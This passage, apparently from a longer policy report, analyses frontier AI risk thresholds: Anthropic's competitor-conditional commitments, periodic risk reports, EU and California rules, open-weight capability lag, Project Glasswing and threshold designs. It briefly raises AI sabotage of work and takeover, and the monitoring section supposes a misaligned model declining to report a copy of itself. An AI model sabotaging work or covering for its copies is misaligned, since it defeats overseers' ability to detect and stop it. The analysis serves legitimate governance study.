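The 2026 rewrite went further and changed the commitment in Anthropic's first policy to pause the development of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not promise to follow the recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

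An appendix sets out when competitors' behavior would oblige Anthropic to delay. The first two commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
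| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

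The last row follows from what the first three leave out. The same model with the same test results could fall into the first, second or fourth situation, so the obligation depends on one part of the outside world, rival companies. A competitor's announcement might move Anthropic from one row to another, but better hospital preparedness or network security would not.

These clauses also require facts that are hard to obtain. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. That creates a conflict of interest, because Anthropic decides whether it still has a significant lead and also profits from releasing the model.

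If Anthropic considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy. Anthropic also defines "marginal risk" more narrowly than usual, comparing its own risk only with the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

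### What periodic reports add

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research capability. It acknowledged that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage work. Two weeks later, Anthropic introduced regular risk reports in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

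Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. The report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must explain how abilities, threats and safeguards fit together, estimate the remaining risk, and state whether the benefits justify it. It must also report where its practice differed from what the previous report described.

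A test of a single model before release cannot do most of this. If Anthropic gave an existing model far more authority within the company, the model's test scores would stay the same, but Anthropic would have to consider the change in its next risk report. A regular report can also reveal safeguards that have weakened since the company described them. METR's assessment of four AI companies has a similar advantage and the added benefit of coming from an outsider.

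The reports are less well suited to changes outside the company. They must include threat models and "any other considerations material to our risk analysis", so Anthropic could discuss society's defenses there, but no item requires it to. Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when an internal model may pose significantly greater risks than any it has analyzed. A serious weakening of the world's computer security would meet neither condition, so an analysis of it could wait up to six months for the next regular report.

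Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The reviewers must have reasons to be candid and no financial interest in Anthropic. These conditions address a problem METR acknowledged in its own pilot, which was that it depends on good relations with companies.

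### Rules that rely on the companies' own thresholds

The EU and California both rely on frameworks written by the companies rather than on a common scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for managing risk. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

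According to Jackson and colleagues, SB 53 requires developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk that trigger mitigation and disclosure. But fining companies for breaking their own rules gives them an incentive to write vague ones, because a company with a vague framework is harder to fine. How much the law improves the thresholds will depend on whether officials accept phrases such as "sufficient uplift" as measurable.

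The EU Code's definition of loss of control involves conditions outside the model, because people's ability to direct or shut down a model depends on their tools and organization as well as on the model's abilities. Two companies with identical models could reach different conclusions about the risk of losing control if only one of them could find and stop every running copy.

The laws have also led companies to write additional documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a framework to explain how its practices meet the European and Californian requirements. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on loss of control. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. Someone who wants to know when a company must act may now have to read two frameworks and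 work out which one applies.

### Grades from outside

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting practices from one another's frameworks.

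The criteria follow a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also an author of the assessment. The grades therefore partly measure how far each company is from SaferAI's own proposal. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. This finding is the most relevant to the outside world, and it depends less on the choice of criteria. Unless a company defines that limit, outsiders cannot tell whether a change in the world has pushed a model past it.

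Stelling and colleagues object to measuring risk relative to competitors because this could let standards weaken across the industry. For example, if a careless developer releases a critical-risk model, OpenAI may consider releasing a similar one, and a third company can then cite both to justify its own release. Anthropic gave nearly the same warning in 2023, when it refused to count other companies' models for fear of a "race to the bottom".

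The assessment also notes that changing threats outside the company could require new safeguards even if the model's abilities stay constant. This point from ordinary risk management counts against the context-free reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review of the company's 2025 revision, raises a related concern. It considers the revision clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but not much of a commitment, because the revision does not say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

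Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, found that developers who set cyber thresholds often fail to say whether they are assessing a model's raw ability or its ability combined with features of its environment. A model might automate attacks on hardened targets when an expert uses it but fail when a novice does. If the threshold does not specify the user's skill, a company can test with novices, report that the model failed, and underestimate what an expert could do with it. They analyzed Anthropic's policy before its rewrite, but OpenAI assessed Astra in August using the levels they criticized.

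One proposal is to build thresholds on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables with a probability for each variable's possible states. The variables might include the model's ability, the attacker's skill, and the target's security. When new evidence changes one variable, the network recalculates the probability of harm.

A small invented example shows what this would add. Suppose a capable model causes serious harm in 50% of attacks on unmonitored companies and 5% of attacks on monitored ones. If m is the share of companies with monitoring, the overall chance of harm per attack is

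m × 5% + (1 − m) × 50%.

The result is 41% if 20% of companies are monitored and 14% if 80% are monitored. The model's ability is the same in both cases, and readers can see which assumption about the world produced each figure.

The method is only as good as those assumptions. Jackson and colleagues expect data on AI-enabled attacks to be sparse and suggest filling gaps with expert estimates, weighted by the experts' confidence. Confident experts can still be wrong, and their errors may be harder to notice in a precise-looking probability than in a vague phrase.

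## Whether a threshold should move when defenses change

Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model scores 50% on a hacking test, and over the next two years most companies learn to stop the attacks in that test. A model that scores 50% is then less dangerous than it was when the developer set the threshold. If companies instead give AI agents broad access to their systems during those two years, a model that scores 40% may be more dangerous than one that scored 50% used to be. Some frameworks already let a company's obligations change with its rivals' behavior, and they could also let those obligations change with defenses.

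### A fixed limit on risk and a moving capability level

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how nuclear engineers approached a similar question. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered equivalent to the risks people normally accept in everyday life. Because the limit applies to deaths rather than reactor size, engineers can run a larger reactor within it if they build better containment, and the same reactor may exceed it if a town grows up next to the plant.

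Most AI thresholds are set at a level of capability. The argument for moving them is that society's limit on risk should stay fixed, but the capability needed to reach that limit depends on the state of the world. A fixed capability threshold would therefore trigger safeguards too early when defenses improve and too late when access or reliance grows.

| Change in the world | What the same test result now means |
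|---|---|
| Companies patch software faster | Less danger from attacks on known flaws; little change for a model that finds new ones |
| Companies give AI agents wider permissions | More danger, and less reassurance from a low score |
| Another developer releases a comparable open-weight model | More danger in the world, but less added by releasing this model |
| Operators put AI in charge of critical infrastructure | More danger, because misuse takes less skill and a shutdown does more harm |

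These changes can happen together. A hospital might patch its computers faster because it has given an AI agent administrator access to all of them. That lowers the risk from outside attackers and raises the risk from the agent, so no single adjustment to the threshold would be right for both.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) distinguishes between changing what AI can do or who can get it, and adapting society to it. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. Britain similarly used speed limits and safety campaigns to reduce pedestrian deaths without banning driving.

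Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptations by when they act. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defense stops the use from causing its first harm, and remedy limits the damage afterward. They apply this to the gradual loss of control that can come from delegating decisions to AI. Avoidance could mean banning such automation in high-stakes fields until the systems have proved trustworthy, defense could mean audits and human approval, and remedy could mean removing a harmful AI from its role, much as antitrust agencies intervene against companies. They offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim they would work. But the examples show that defenses against takeover include laws and institutions as well as software patches.

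They argue for adaptation partly because training costs are falling. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build a dangerous model, it becomes harder to control all of them.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning the best models at any time, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. A government might restrict the frontier for years, because training the best model keeps getting more expensive. But a fixed capability gets cheaper and spreads, so restrictions on it have to reach more and more people. Toner therefore wants governments to use the adaptation window, the time between a capability's first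 appearance and its wide availability, to build defenses. They can lengthen the window by delaying the spread a little or by forecasting the capability earlier.

Toner explicitly excludes takeover from this argument. People have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. The timing also differs, because a terrorist group may have to wait months for an open-weight copy of a model, while the developer runs the original from the first day. If that model is misaligned and already helps to build its successors, the danger begins before the window does, and any preparation has to come earlier.

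The window is more useful against a worm that runs on a small open-weight model. Such a worm needs a fixed level of capability, and people can patch servers and replace insecure devices before that capability becomes common.

### How long the window lasts

On May 29, 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Open-weight models*, which estimates the gap between open-weight and closed models in general. It estimates that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch AI's capability index was eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

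In hacking, AISI found that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months. Its July analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared models on 70 short tasks and on its simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, from June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On The Last Ones, a 32-step network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has few such networks.

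The two organizations disagree about the trend. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so it sees the lag shrinking, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it has widened slightly since October 2025. Both can be right, because Epoch measures general ability and AISI measures hacking, where open models may have caught up faster. AISI's figure is therefore more relevant to someone preparing to defend a network.

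Neither figure predicts the next window. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warns that the recent lag does not show whether open models will match them. The first evidence came in July with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models.

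TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The agencies nevertheless judged that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, if somebody directed it and gave it access to the network. So time was running out for a small company with poor security while a company with better security still had some left, a difference that a single number of months doesn't show.

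The lag also doesn't reflect the cost of an attack. At advertised prices, a full run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Once a capability spreads, attackers can afford more attempts and have fewer safeguards to get around.

### What defenders did with early access

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organizations, but not the public, access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. By May 22, about 50 partners had joined. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in total, with most finding hundreds each. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

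Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which often depend on volunteers. Repairs went much more slowly there. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. This was partly because many reports were recent, but some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

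Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, checked the public records about five months after the project began. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, out of 26,153 that Anthropic said it had found. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws. The share fixed was therefore either 0.8% or 1.6%, after about as long as the lag AISI had measured.

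Both percentages understate the progress on dangerous flaws, because the 26,153 include minor and unconfirmed ones. Outside firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated serious, confirming 62% as serious and finding that 9% were not real flaws. The ledger also leaves out most of what companies repaired in their own products. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model available to any customer, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says the difference is largely because these businesses were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

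The security expert Bruce Schneier was more skeptical in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check its claims. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, restricting the model gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic thought, because attackers could already find many of the same flaws with other models.

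Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that the restrictions no longer mattered much because freely available models had closed the gap. Kimi K3's results a month later suggest that he overstated the case, at least for long attacks. But on either view the restrictions give defenders months of extra time, and the remaining work depends more on people than on access to the model. A volunteer with 40 unread bug reports gains little from another month in which attackers lack Mythos, unless somebody also pays for help.

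In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that safety is not a property of a model, call Project Glasswing important but insufficient because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remain poorly defended. They would rather governments invest in defending them than restrict models, but they admit that this requires many agencies to cooperate and that the US government has a poor record of getting them to do so. A developer should therefore wait to raise a threshold until a government's defense program has made attacks harder, rather than raise it when the program is announced.

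None of the Glasswing figures measures how much repairs change what a model can do against real networks. They count flaws and patches, but owners still have to install the patches, and attackers may have other flaws to use. Measuring the change would require running the same saved model against copies of real networks from before and after the repairs.

### Two kinds of moving baseline

Jackson and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can make rising risk seem normal, which is a strong objection to comparing a model with its rivals. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year with no powerful public model and 5% with one or more. Two developers are about to release equally powerful models. Each can say that its own release adds no risk, because the other's will raise the risk to 5% anyway. Each is right if the other goes ahead, but the two releases together raise the risk fivefold.

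A threshold that depends on defenses does not have this flaw, as long as the limit on total risk stays fixed. If society's limit were 2%, neither release would be acceptable if it meant a 5% risk, regardless of which came first. If a rival's model made defenses less effective, the threshold would become stricter instead of looser.

Such a threshold can still cause a less obvious kind of normalization. If hospitals and companies halve their exposure to attack, and developers respond by releasing models twice as capable, the risk stays at the limit. People who paid for the better defenses may have wanted to be safer rather than to make room for more capable AI. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore decide in advance how much of any improvement to keep as extra safety.

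### Measuring defenses, and who does it

A test score is much easier to obtain than a measure of how well a country could withstand an attack. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring this ability with indicators of how vulnerable a society is to begin with, how well it can cope right after a shock, and how well it is preparing for later ones. For cyberattacks, the indicators might include reliance on digital services, how quickly people install patches, and the supply of security professionals.

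They tried the framework on Australia with public data but could not say whether the country was resilient enough, because they had no standard for adequate resilience. Many of their sources ranked countries, which is a poor basis for a threshold because the rankings would stay the same if every country's defenses deteriorated equally. They also found no cybersecurity index with useful detail, and much of the data was out of date. One of their suggested proxies for the number of security professionals is the number of people who use GitHub, a website for sharing code, which would include many programmers who know little about security.

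Gandhi and colleagues call their framework a preliminary input to risk assessment, and nobody should use it to calculate a legal threshold yet. But whoever sets a fixed threshold still has to guess how strong the defenses will be, and that guess stays in force even if it turns out to be wrong.

Better data would not settle who should interpret it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers and safety organizations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the public. In Starr's view, experts in a democracy should estimate the risk and leave others to decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West are writing mainly about military AI and regard "existential" risks as speculative, so they probably would not welcome any takeover threshold. Their objection still applies to a threshold that moves, because a developer that profits from releasing a model has a reason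 to overestimate how strong defenses are.

Project Glasswing is a small example. Among the flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity thinks generic prompting may explain the difference, and nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. But a regulator that relied on the developer's ratings would have misjudged how much danger the project had found and removed. Garrity could notice the difference because Anthropic had published a ledger. An outside body could check defenses in general in the same way if developers and network owners had to share their data, and an elected government could then set the limit on risk.

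### Releases that nobody can take back

If defenses weaken, a developer can restore restrictions on a model it hosts, but it can't recall published weights. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

So the same defenses can justify wider access to a hosted model without justifying the release of its weights. When deciding whether to release weights, today's defenses matter less than the weakest defenses likely during the years when someone might still run the model.

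Defenses may also be weaker than they look if they share a cause of failure. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of intrusions will together miss only 1%. If both run on the same AI model, they may miss the same 10%, in which case the second adds nothing. An attacker who can use that model can practice against it. In a takeover attempt the problem could be worse, because a misaligned model might decline to report a copy of itself.

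Organizations can reduce this risk by using monitors from different developers and keeping protections that don't rely on AI. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs, partly because they help even when a patch arrives late. Anyone measuring defenses should count several monitors built on the same model as little more than one, unless tests show they fail at different times.

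### Three designs applied to one model

Suppose a model breaks into unprotected company networks in 40% of its sandbox attempts and never gets into protected ones. Suppose also that a government requires developers to apply strict controls, such as serving the model only to vetted customers, whenever more than 10% of its attacks on randomly chosen companies would succeed.

If u is the share of companies that are open to attack, the model's real success rate is 40% × u. The score at which a model reaches the government's limit is

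threshold = 10% / u.

In the second year, companies improve their patching and monitoring. In the third, they connect AI agents to their internal systems, which gives attackers new ways in.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies open to attack | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Attacks by this model that would succeed | 20% | 8% | 16% |
| Fixed threshold of 12.5% | Strict controls | Strict controls | Strict controls |
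| Threshold that follows defenses | 20%: strict controls | 50%: no strict controls | 25%: strict controls |
| Review after any major change | Strict controls | Wider access, but weights stay private | Strict controls return |

The fixed threshold is based on the pessimistic assumption that 80% of companies are open to attack. Setting it takes only one judgment about defenses, which the government can make in public before any particular company's profits depend on it. The threshold gives the right answer in the first and third years, but in the second it keeps a useful model from many people, including small firms and hospitals that might have used it to find their own security flaws. If most new models soon exceed 12.5%, developers will also press the government to abandon the threshold. Nor is it completely safe, because it limits how often attacks succeed but not how many there are. At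 an 8% success rate, 100,000 attacks would produce 8,000 break-ins.

A threshold that follows defenses is right every year only if someone measures u accurately and in time. The second-year decision reverses once u passes 25%. If a survey found 20% when the truth was 30%, the model would operate without strict controls even though 12% of its attacks would succeed. Delay causes the same problem. If u rises steadily from 20% to 40% over twelve months, it passes 25% after three, and an annual survey would leave the model without strict controls for the other nine. Nine months is longer than the recent lag between closed and open models. If the developer published the weights in the second year, even a perfect survey in the third would come too late to bring the model under strict controls.

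Under a review requirement, the developer must reassess the model before continuing as usual if the model's capability, its access or the world's defenses change. The change does not move the threshold directly. Someone still has to notice it, but there is no need to express the state of all defenses as one number, and reviewers can treat hosted access differently from published weights. In the example, the new agent connections in the third year would prompt a review because they change access, even if no one had yet measured their effect on u.

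*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper by an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies think tank, recommends that government agencies buying frontier AI require recurring evaluations, and a reassessment whenever a model's performance changes materially. It also says that danger comes from the relationship between a model's skills, the person using it, the workflow and the environment. By that reasoning, a material change in the environment should lead to a reassessment too.

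This design can miss gradual change. If thousands of companies each give their agents slightly more access every month, no single month may look different enough to prompt a review. Reviewers should therefore compare current conditions with those at the last full assessment, not with last month's, and should carry out a new assessment after a set time even if nothing seems to have changed. A developer could also keep operating as before during a long review, so the rule has to state which controls apply until the review ends. The most serious weakness is that a review guarantees only that somebody will look at the question. If the reviewers depend on the developer, or approve whatever they are given, a review may achieve less than a crude fixed threshold.

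For a few well-understood attacks, officials may eventually measure defenses well enough to tie a threshold to them. Defenses against takeover are much harder to measure because they include people's ability to notice an AI gaining influence, agree to shut it down, and live without it. No survey measures how much of the world is open to takeover, so a formula for moving the threshold would lack the data it needs. Required reviews are therefore better for models that a developer can still restrict or withdraw, as long as someone independent can overrule the developer. For published weights, a pessimistic fixed threshold is safer because a mistaken review can't be corrected after release, even though the threshold will sometimes hold back a model that would have done no harm.
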